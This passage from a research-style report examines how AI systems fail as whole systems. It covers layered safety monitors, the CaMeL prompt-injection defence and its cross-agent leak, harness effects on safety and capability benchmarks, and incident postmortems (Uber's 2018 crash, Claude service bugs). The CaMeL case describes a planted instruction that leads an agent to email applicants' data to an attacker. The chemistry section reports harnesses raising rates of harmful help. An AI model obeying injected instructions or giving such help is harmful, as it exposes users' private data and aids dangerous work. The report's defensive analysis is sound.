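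Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. In a car, the middle layer could be a second AI system with its own sensors, which would only have to detect that something is in the way, not identify it. A simple emergency brake would back it up. The middle layer could be imperfect, because it only needs to make emergency braking rare. But emergency braking mainly prevents forward collisions, and one US study sorted accidents between human drivers into 37 categories. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest different backups for different conditions, such as radar and hard braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras and speed control on motorways.

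Designers can also make the job easier. A shuttle bus with its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians in traffic. Driverless trains already benefit from fences and platform doors that open only when a train is in the station.

### Monitors that add their own hazards

A car's main system might correctly identify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. If the emergency system detects only an obstruction, it will brake hard, perhaps with a lorry close behind. To avoid this, the main system must account for how the emergency system will react. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers must design the layers together rather than add a monitor to a finished product. Combining sensors can also be hazardous, as in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the software kept reclassifying the victim and braked too late.

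CaMeL can also fail when several protected agents work together, even if each agent keeps its own guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The database contained a malicious instruction, which the database agent and the coordinating agent both kept away from their planners. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user, so its planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

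Such leaks were rare in their larger test, which ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran it. Every remaining success crossed a boundary between agents in this way. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues note that stronger attacks have worked against all the leading models in a large study. To stop the leaks, they made agents send each other instructions and data separately, and had the interpreter reject any instruction that contained a tool's output. No attack then succeeded, but the change lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

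A refusal can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an attacker who sees a refused request in full may learn about the private data used to write it, but seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. Garby and colleagues found a related gap in CaMeL, where a policy's decision to block a program can depend on a secret and software outside the interpreter lets the program try again. If each attempt answers one yes-or-no question, 20 attempts can identify one value among about a million.

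Supporters of this approach can reply that these are faults in ordinary software, which engineers can find and repair, and that engineers can sometimes prove a whole class of faults is absent. Garby and colleagues wrote their harness in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that its tracking of secret and untrusted data has no gaps of this kind beyond the limited leaks their definition allows. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model. But the Lean proof assumes that developers label every data source correctly and check every route by which data can leave. Developers who did not realize that displaying an answer can send data out might have left the route EchoLeak used unchecked.

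### Deciding what counts as unsafe

Software can easily check whether a drone is within 65 metres of a boundary, but many language tasks have no such test. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a person who asks a model to rewrite a passage may be a student hiding plagiarism or someone improving a text in their second language, and the passage may be identical in both cases. A list of banned words can keep insults out of suggested email replies, but it will not catch a polite reply that is false. A second model could judge the output, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

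Limits are easier to set when the system has a narrower job. A program that gives medical advice never needs instructions for making chemical weapons, so its developers can block them without deciding who might have a good reason to ask. The harness can also check an action's effects rather than its wording, for example by blocking deletions from a live database.

When a model produces a plan, a schedule or a piece of code, engineers can test it with conventional tools, however the model arrived at it. This works only if the tools can analyse what the model produced. For example, a simulator designed for ordinary aircraft might be no use for a lopsided one.

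For everything else, designers can ask a person to approve an action or make it easy to undo. Kästner warns that people who see too many requests for approval start clicking through them without reading. Undoing works well for edits to a file with a saved history, but not for an email that has been sent. Medical advice is even harder to make safe. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that most patients could not check an explanation of it, and the harm may be done once a patient follows it. In such cases safety still depends heavily on how often the model is right.

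## Do a model's test results predict how the whole system behaves?

When safety depends on how often a model is right, its test score is useful only if it predicts what will happen in use. The two pedestrian detectors with the same score were an invented example of how that prediction could fail. Researchers have since compared real models' test scores with the behavior of the whole system, first in driving and later with language models.

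### Steering errors and crashes

Some driving models turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. Researchers can test them open-loop, by comparing their angles with the driver's on a recorded drive, or closed-loop, by letting them steer, usually in a simulator.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering models in the CARLA driving simulator. The models differed in network size, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes of driving to 80 hours. The researchers compared each model's average squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the half of the models with the smallest errors, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Leaving out the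 worst half probably lowered that figure, since it narrowed the range of scores. Still, two models with the same error of 0.0066 in that town completed 4% and 56% of their trips.

A developer might use such scores to choose between versions of a model. Codevilla and colleagues tried this for six design choices in each of two towns. The version with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, compared with about 4 expected from guessing. Another measure counted how often the error was large relative to the correct steering angle, and the version that scored best on it drove best in 10 cases.

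Average error is a poor guide partly because it ignores direction. Suppose a car on a straight road travels at speed $v$ with its front wheels turned slightly wrong, by an angle $\varepsilon$ in radians. If $L$ is the distance between its axles, then after time $t$ it has drifted sideways by about

$$y \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,(vt)^2}{2L}.$$

Two steering models whose errors have the same average size can move a car off its line by very different amounts. At 10 metres per second, with axles 2.7 metres apart, a constant error of half a degree moves the car about 1.5 metres sideways in three seconds. If the half-degree error alternates between left and right with every image instead, the car barely leaves its line.

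A good driver would notice the drift and correct it. But a model that has drifted receives images unlike any from a careful driver's trip, and the open-loop test contains few such images. When Codevilla and colleagues added recordings with deliberately disturbed steering, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.54. With images from two extra side-facing cameras, it reached 0.77. An open-loop test can therefore improve a great deal if it includes the situations that the model's own mistakes would create.

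Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, connected steering models from a public competition to a commercial simulator. They counted a safety violation whenever the car strayed 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Every large open-loop error led to a severe violation when the model drove, but many violations occurred without a large error because small ones built up. The group reported the same pattern in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). In these experiments, a bad open-loop score was a good reason to reject a model, but a good score was weak evidence that the model could keep the car in its lane.

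In 2023, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the comparison after reconsidering several of its assumptions, and added a physical radio-controlled car. They found that model-level failures did match system-level ones, in simulation and on the real car, when they looked at the stretch of road before each failure and used similar-looking images with accurate steering labels. Model-level tests could therefore detect the errors, though an average over the whole drive could obscure them. But a tester must know where the car fails before examining the road leading up to that point, and finding this out normally requires a closed-loop test.

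### Open-loop driving scores in 2026

Modern driving systems usually plan a short path instead of a single steering angle, and the traditional open-loop score is the distance between that path and the one a human drove. *LaWanle* (2026) explains that this score rewards a model for continuing the car's current motion. A small network once matched the best scores on a popular dataset using only the car's speed and acceleration.

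Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results to see whether newer scores predict closed-loop driving better than the traditional score, which measures error. Across seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the traditional score and closed-loop driving. A correlation of −1 would mean that systems with smaller errors always drove better. Calculating the rank correlation from the seven systems in their table gives −0.14. With so few systems, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

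They also examined NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks four seconds of planned driving against replayed traffic. Its score is

$$N \times D \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12},$$

where $N$ is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, $D$ for staying on the drivable area, $T$ for keeping enough time before a possible collision, $P$ for making progress and $C$ for comfort. Causing a collision or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero. Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, a great improvement on the distance between paths.

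Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and avoiding collisions only 0.45. But all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, a range too narrow to show how much collisions matter. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. One system, SafeDrive, had the best results on all three safety measures and came third on NAVSIM, but it fell to fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A regulator who cared mainly about crashes might not regard that as a failure. The correlation of 0.90 therefore shows that one mixture of safety and progress predicts another, but not how well open-loop collision scores predict crashes.

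Other recent measurements are less encouraging. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares open-loop test scores with closed-loop driving for models that handle both images and language. The rank correlation was 0.66 for tests of identifying what is in a scene, 0.60 for tests of putting the scene together, and 0.42 for tests of more complex reasoning. *LaWanle* cites a comparison on 28 kinds of road events, in which the best of 20 learned systems succeeded 62% of the time and a rule-based planner 81%. Gains in open-loop score did not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving.

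Test results seem to predict system behavior best when the models being compared have similar designs. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as engineers gave one family of models more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. A company with a settled design might reasonably use open-loop scores to screen its next version, but a buyer has less reason to trust them when comparing rival designs.

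### Sixty thousand safety tests

Even when a chatbot answers a single question, a harness can change what the model reads and how many times it runs. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much such changes affect scores on safety benchmarks. He gave up to 2,617 questions to each of six leading models, both directly and through three simple harnesses, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. He registered the main hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

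The questions came from four sources. The first tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, and the second tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. The third tests whether it refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fourth tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. All the questions are multiple choice except the ones about refusal.

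The *ReAct* harness let the model use a calculator, a text search and a notepad before it answered. In the *multi-agent* harness, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer for bias, sycophancy and other faults, and the first copy could then revise it. The *map-reduce* harness had the model break each question into smaller ones, answer these in separate calls, and combine the answers in a final call.

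Without a harness, 75.9% of answers were safe. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drop for map-reduce was 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Before the experiment, Gringras had decided to treat any change within two points as negligible, and ReAct and the critic met that standard.

The ReAct result may provide less evidence about agents than it seems to, because the harness called the model again only when the model used a tool. In about three-quarters of the runs with the relevant records, the model never used one, so those runs were little more than a direct question with different instructions.

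Gringras also found that harness type explained just 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. It would be easy to conclude that harnesses hardly matter. But each outcome is a single safe or unsafe answer, and such outcomes vary a lot for other reasons. If the four groups were equal in size, their average safety rate would be 73.65%, and the share explained by harness type would be roughly

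$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(0.0225^2+0.0145^2+0.0135^2+0.0505^2\right)}{0.7365\times 0.2635}\approx 0.004.$$

That is close to the reported 0.5%, so a harness can account for a tiny share of the variation and still cause one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions. The benchmarks account for a larger share partly because some are harder than others. Without a harness, models gave the desired answer to 90.8% of the bias questions but 33.8% of the sycophancy questions.

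The averages also combine very different models. The table gives the change in safety, in percentage points, when each model moved from direct questions to map-reduce.

| Model | All benchmarks | Sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | no valid data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |

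On sycophancy, the average change across models was +0.4 points, but the changes for Opus and Llama differed by 35.6 points. A developer who tested map-reduce with Llama would have concluded that it reduces sycophancy, and one who tested it with Opus would have concluded the opposite.

The critic's small average effect also hides a large drop in accuracy on one type of bias question. Some of the bias questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage contains the answer.

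A follow-up experiment suggests that the instructions mattered more than the number of calls. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only how strongly the prompts warned against bias. With the mildest version, every model's accuracy on the bias questions stayed within four points of its score without the extra calls. With the strongest, Opus lost 2.3 points and Mistral lost 22. The strong warnings made models more likely to answer "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer.

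### How the answer options went missing

Much of the damage from map-reduce occurred because the model usually left out the answer options when it broke a multiple-choice question into smaller questions. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, Gringras found the options in 75 of the inputs to the first step, but in only 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 of the inputs to the workers. The final call received the original question with its options and had to choose among them using answers that the workers had usually written without seeing them.

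To check whether this caused the lower scores, he added the options to every worker's prompt and told the workers to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions, half about bias and half about misconceptions. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through the original map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it recovered about 91% of its loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama had lost 15 safe answers and recovered none. Because the workers were also told to consider the options, these percentages may not measure the effect of the missing options alone.

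This fault may have made the test harder, since many real users do not supply a list of answers, but a tester could easily report that the harness made the model less safe. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In the open-ended form, the models did 19.6 points better at resisting sycophancy and 4.8 points better on bias. But a program marked the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the marking.

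The scoring method can even reverse a result. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. With that method, one measure of DeepSeek's behaviour got 14.2 points worse under a harness, but with a model as the judge, it improved by 3.6 points. The keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras checked.

The smaller questions that Opus and Llama wrote may help explain why the two models moved in opposite directions on sycophancy, a difference that missing options do not explain. About half of Opus's sets of questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. When these details were absent, Opus resisted sycophancy 46.0% of the time, close to its direct rate of 49.0%, while Llama resisted it 35.8% of the time, far above its direct rate of 11.0%. When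 the details were present, the rates were 18.7% for Opus and 12.4% for Llama. Leaving out the user's views may have helped Llama, and repeating them may have hurt Opus. However, Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions with and without these details may have differed in other ways.

The whole study calls for caution. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, although map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when he left Opus out. He used simple harnesses rather than commercial products, and the benchmarks do not cover dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons. He also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would describe these models, getting 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the study provides little support for basing a release decision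 on such a score.

### Harmful requests in chemistry software

Lee, Sriram and Erichson reported much larger effects in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026). They ran four versions of GPT in each of five harnesses that other researchers had built for work in chemistry and biology. They made 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, and counted a request as successful if at least one of the three replies was harmful.

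When the researchers made the requests without any trick, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of them outside a harness. The rate was 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent, but only 2% in STELLA and 4% in CACTUS. DrugAgent also raised GPT-5.5's rate from 4% to 50%. None of the five harnesses raised the rate for GPT-6-Luna, which gave harmful help on 4% of the requests outside a harness and on 2% to 4% inside one.

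That last result is reassuring but imprecise, because 4% of 50 requests is only two. If a harness's true rate were 10%, an experiment of this size would still find two or fewer successes about one time in nine. Refusals alone don't explain why GPT-6-Luna's harmful replies stayed rare in DrugAgent, because its explicit refusals fell there from 46% of replies to about 9%. Some of its replies may have been incomplete or useless, which Bisconti and colleagues would class as a capability failure, not as safe behaviour.

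An adaptive attack, which rewords a request based on the model's earlier replies, succeeded more often with a harness in nearly every combination, including those with GPT-6-Luna.

Greater capability alone does not explain why these harnesses made the models less safe. On a set of difficult science questions, STELLA raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 62% to 76% without raising its rate of harmful help, while DrugAgent cut its accuracy to 28% and raised the rate to 72%. The low accuracy also makes it unclear how dangerous the harmful replies were. Copies of GPT-5.5 judged them, and Lee and colleagues say experts still need to check whether the chemistry was correct. Even so, the model had clearly become more willing to help with harmful requests, and a developer who relied on its 2% rate would have had no warning of the change.

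Lee and colleagues could not identify the cause. When they switched off tools or memory in two of the harnesses, most of the added risk remained. Instructions, tools and repeated calls depend on one another, so removing one part can disrupt the rest, and researchers may end up testing a different system.

### Harnesses and capability

The same model can also look more or less capable depending on the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 general-assistant questions, which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One harness was a plain ReAct loop, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

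On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness, excluding attempts that failed because of a bug in the software connecting the harness to the model. The difference is 14 points if those attempts count as wrong answers. Excluding them makes sense when measuring the model's ability, but someone deciding whether to use the product would want them included.

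Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, did have the largest difference on the easier questions, at 23 points. But on the harder ones, Opus had the largest difference after he removed the attempts affected by the bug. GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones, so the results depended more on the model's family than on its strength.

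The comparison is imperfect. The ReAct harness had a web browser, while the others had a search tool, and half of the 30 combinations of model, harness and difficulty were missing some attempts. The gap between the best and worst scores also tends to overstate the real difference between harnesses. Even if three harnesses were equally good, chance would separate the best score from the worst by about 1.7 times the standard error of each score, on average. With a standard error of three points, that gap is about five points, so GPT-5.5's small differences could be mostly noise, but Opus's 28-point difference could not.

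Small models may depend on their harness even more. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that can run on a laptop. A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in this harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. Those three harnesses ended 53 of their 54 runs with the model within two minutes, although they had at least 90 minutes available. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, which may have favoured their harness. Even so, the low score doesn't measure how well the model could have done the tasks, because it hardly attempted them.

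Time limits can create a similar gap for large models. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents complete technical tasks by typing commands. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to the Terminus-2 harness lowered its accuracy on this benchmark by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the model could do the work in either harness but needed more time in Terminus-2.

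### When the computer changes the score

The memory and processing power available to an agent can also affect its test results. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, and changed only these resources. The six settings ranged from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

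The success rate increased because fewer attempts failed from infrastructure errors and because the extra resources made the tasks easier. Under the strict setting, the testing system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its resource allowance, even for a moment, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut these errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory.

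The memory limit in a test can change which model looks better. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of software libraries. Under strict limits, this used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less. Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than three points unless they know the testers used matching setups.

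Terminal-Bench's maintainers have acted on this. For version 4.0, they used Anthropic's method to find a level of resources that would not affect the results, and gave agents eight hours for every task. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight others, for reasons such as publicly available solutions or because every recent model could solve them. Users can now tell from the version number what to do after an update. If the first digit changes, they must run their agents again. If the second changes, they need only regrade old runs, and if only the third changes, old results still stand.

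Fixing faulty tasks can change agents' scores without much changing their order. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised some scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the fixes had a correlation of 0.958. Changing the harness may be more disruptive. Starace cites a study of 33 harnesses in which models largely kept their order but their scores became harder to predict. Wang and Huang cite another study, of 66 combinations of model and harness, in which rankings reversed. A stable ranking may be enough for choosing the best of several models, but deciding whether a product is safe enough requires the actual failure rate, which is more sensitive to the setup.

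### Small averages and large exceptions

Gringras's two averages showing no harm and DrugAgent's 72% can both be right. In the earlier formula for a model's score in a harness, $b_H$ is the harness's general effect and $c_{MH}$ is how well the particular model suits it. Averaging over many models leaves $b_H$ and makes the $c_{MH}$ terms cancel. For map-reduce and sycophancy, the five changes average about half a point but have a standard deviation of 11.5 points. A company that uses one model in one harness gets the result for that combination, which can be far from the average.

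The chemistry results are distributed similarly. Across the 20 combinations of model and harness, the change in the rate of harmful help on plain requests had a median of 1 point, a mean of 9.5 and a maximum of 70. The rate did not increase in ten of the combinations, and it rose by 10 points or more in six. Reporting only the median would miss the systems that most needed attention, though the maximum alone would exaggerate the typical risk.

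The studies also used different kinds of harness. Gringras's were short and general, and two of them kept the original question intact. Lee and colleagues used complete research tools, with their own instructions and ways of working. A model may plausibly refuse less often when a harness presents it with a scientific job, but the experiment did not isolate that effect. Gringras's results give engineers a reason to check, in any harness, whether the information and instructions a model needs still reach every call.

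Model-level scores remain useful within limits. In driving, large open-loop errors reliably signaled trouble, and scores tracked performance well when only the scale of training changed. In chemistry, GPT-6-Luna's low rate of harmful help on plain requests stayed low in all five harnesses. But GPT-5.2 started with an even lower rate, and a developer could not have predicted from that score which harnesses would preserve it.

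### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies asked testers to predict how a new combination would behave before anyone ran it. An experiment could do this with, for example, eight models and eight harnesses from real products, including coding assistants and scientific tools. The tasks would need outcomes that a program can check in the environment, such as whether private data left the system, so that the same grader could score every combination. Every combination would get the same computing resources and time.

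One team would first test the models in a standard harness. It would then see system-level results for half of the 64 combinations, chosen so that every model and every harness appeared several times, and use them to estimate each harness's general effect. For each of the remaining 32, it would publish a prediction that assumes no special interaction:

$$\hat{s}(M,H)=\hat{\mu}+\hat{a}_M+\hat{b}_H.$$

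The estimate $\hat{a}_M$ would come only from the model-level tests. Another team would then run the 32 combinations and compare the results with the predictions.

With 1,000 runs for each combination, the experiment would need 64,000 runs, about as many as Gringras collected. It would cost about $51,000 at the 80 cents per attempt that researchers paid for standard programming tasks, though longer tasks would cost more. If 5% of runs ended in harm, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to detect interactions like those in the chemistry study. The experiment still could not reliably measure very rare harms, because even 1,000 runs without one would rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

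The teams should agree in advance on what would count as success. They might require that 30 of the 32 predictions fall within two points of the result, and that no combination predicted to be safe exceed an agreed limit. If the predictions met that standard, a developer could test a new model once and estimate its risk in a familiar harness. If they failed, the teams could rerun the worst cases, changing the instructions, tools or number of calls one at a time. If one cause explained most of the errors, engineers could test for it in each harness. If none did, a product's developers would have to retest their own combination whenever they changed the model or the harness.

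## Did past failures start inside a part or between parts?

Unlike an experimenter, who can change one part and keep the rest fixed, someone investigating a real failure has to work backwards from logs, simulations and the company's account. The investigator also needs to know what each part was supposed to do, because a failure comes purely from interaction only if every part met its requirements. If nobody wrote those requirements down, two investigators can disagree about whether a part was faulty.

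### A pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

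Uber's software used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. The software generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along it, and an "other" object to stay still. Whenever the label changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its positions from before the change.

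| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
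| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman more than four seconds before the software predicted a collision. Her successive positions would probably have shown that she was crossing, but the software kept discarding them. Its prediction rule relied on labels staying the same, and her label changed. Sound parts can form an unsafe system when, as here, the design of one part assumes something that another part does not provide.

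Uber had also set rules for emergencies, which it defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking rate faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the human operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

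The one-second delay probably made less difference than it seems to. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was about 22 metres from the impact point and travelling at 70 kilometres per hour when the delay began. Under Uber's limits, the brakes would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. Even if braking had started at once, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 kilometres per hour instead of 63.

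The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could brake harder, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, with its system starting to brake 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a closed-track test with a dummy, a standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed down a lot.

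Uber and Volvo disabled a working safety system to remove an interaction hazard. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not replaced the disabled system's full capabilities.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The software recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. But Uber had no formal safety plan, and its software did not account for pedestrians who intended to cross mid-block.

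According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was not monitoring the road because she was distracted by her phone. She was streaming a video and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight.

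The operator's inattention does not rule out an interaction between parts. Her job was to step in when the software failed, and people are bad at watching for failures that rarely happen. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, so its design depended heavily on one person staying alert.

A stronger rival explanation is that the prediction software was faulty because it lacked a requirement any city driver would think of, to allow for people crossing mid-block. Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version also contained other changes. The replay therefore cannot show whether better recognition, keeping her earlier positions or allowing for mid-block crossings would have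 been enough on its own.

### Wrong servers and missing tokens, 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers than usual. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three bugs in the software and settings that run the models. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other two involved more complicated interactions.

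Anthropic was preparing servers that could accept up to a million tokens of input. From 5 August, a routing error sent some shorter requests for the model Sonnet 4 to those servers, where the answers were worse. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests.

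Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing software was faulty from the beginning, but the damage became much greater when another change increased the amount of misrouted traffic. That change would have been harmless if the routing had been correct.

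An average score could easily have missed the early stage. If going to the wrong server lowered a request's chance of success by 20 percentage points, the average would fall by only 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were affected. An evaluation of 1,000 tasks with a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, ten times as large as that drop. With 16% of requests affected, the average would fall by 3.2 points, but only while the share remained that high.

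The other bug affected how Claude's inference software chose tokens. The software normally chooses from only the most likely ones, but in December 2024, engineers found that on one type of chip it sometimes dropped the single most likely token when randomness was set to zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to numerical precision. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the most likely token could differ between steps.

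In late August 2025, the engineers released code that fixed this disagreement. They also removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary, but it had been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests handled together). The fault could also appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

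The best rival explanation is an ordinary defect in one piece of software. The approximate method did not work as intended, and a test with the right batch size might have revealed that. Anthropic fixed the problem by switching to an exact method, without retraining any model. By a strict definition, then, this was not purely an interaction hazard. But interaction explains the timing, because the defect already existed and became visible when engineers removed code that compensated for it.

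Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. These tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that corrects an odd token may still complete a benchmark task, even though users notice its answers have become less reliable. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples to reproduce.

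### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the company's products. It says the service through which other developers use the same models was unaffected, which is good evidence that the models' weights did not cause the problems.

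On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. At the old setting, the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results much faster on most tasks. Users preferred better results, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. Nothing had malfunctioned, and Anthropic had measured the trade-off but misjudged which side of it customers wanted. This was a failure of validation, not verification.

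The change on 26 March did contain a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it chose a particular edit or command. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, the cached text would have expired, so engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

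The code instead deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier actions, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the cache from working, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

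This is a case of information getting lost between parts, but a coding error in the harness explains it just as well. The harness was supposed to delete the reasoning once, but deleted it repeatedly. The change had still passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

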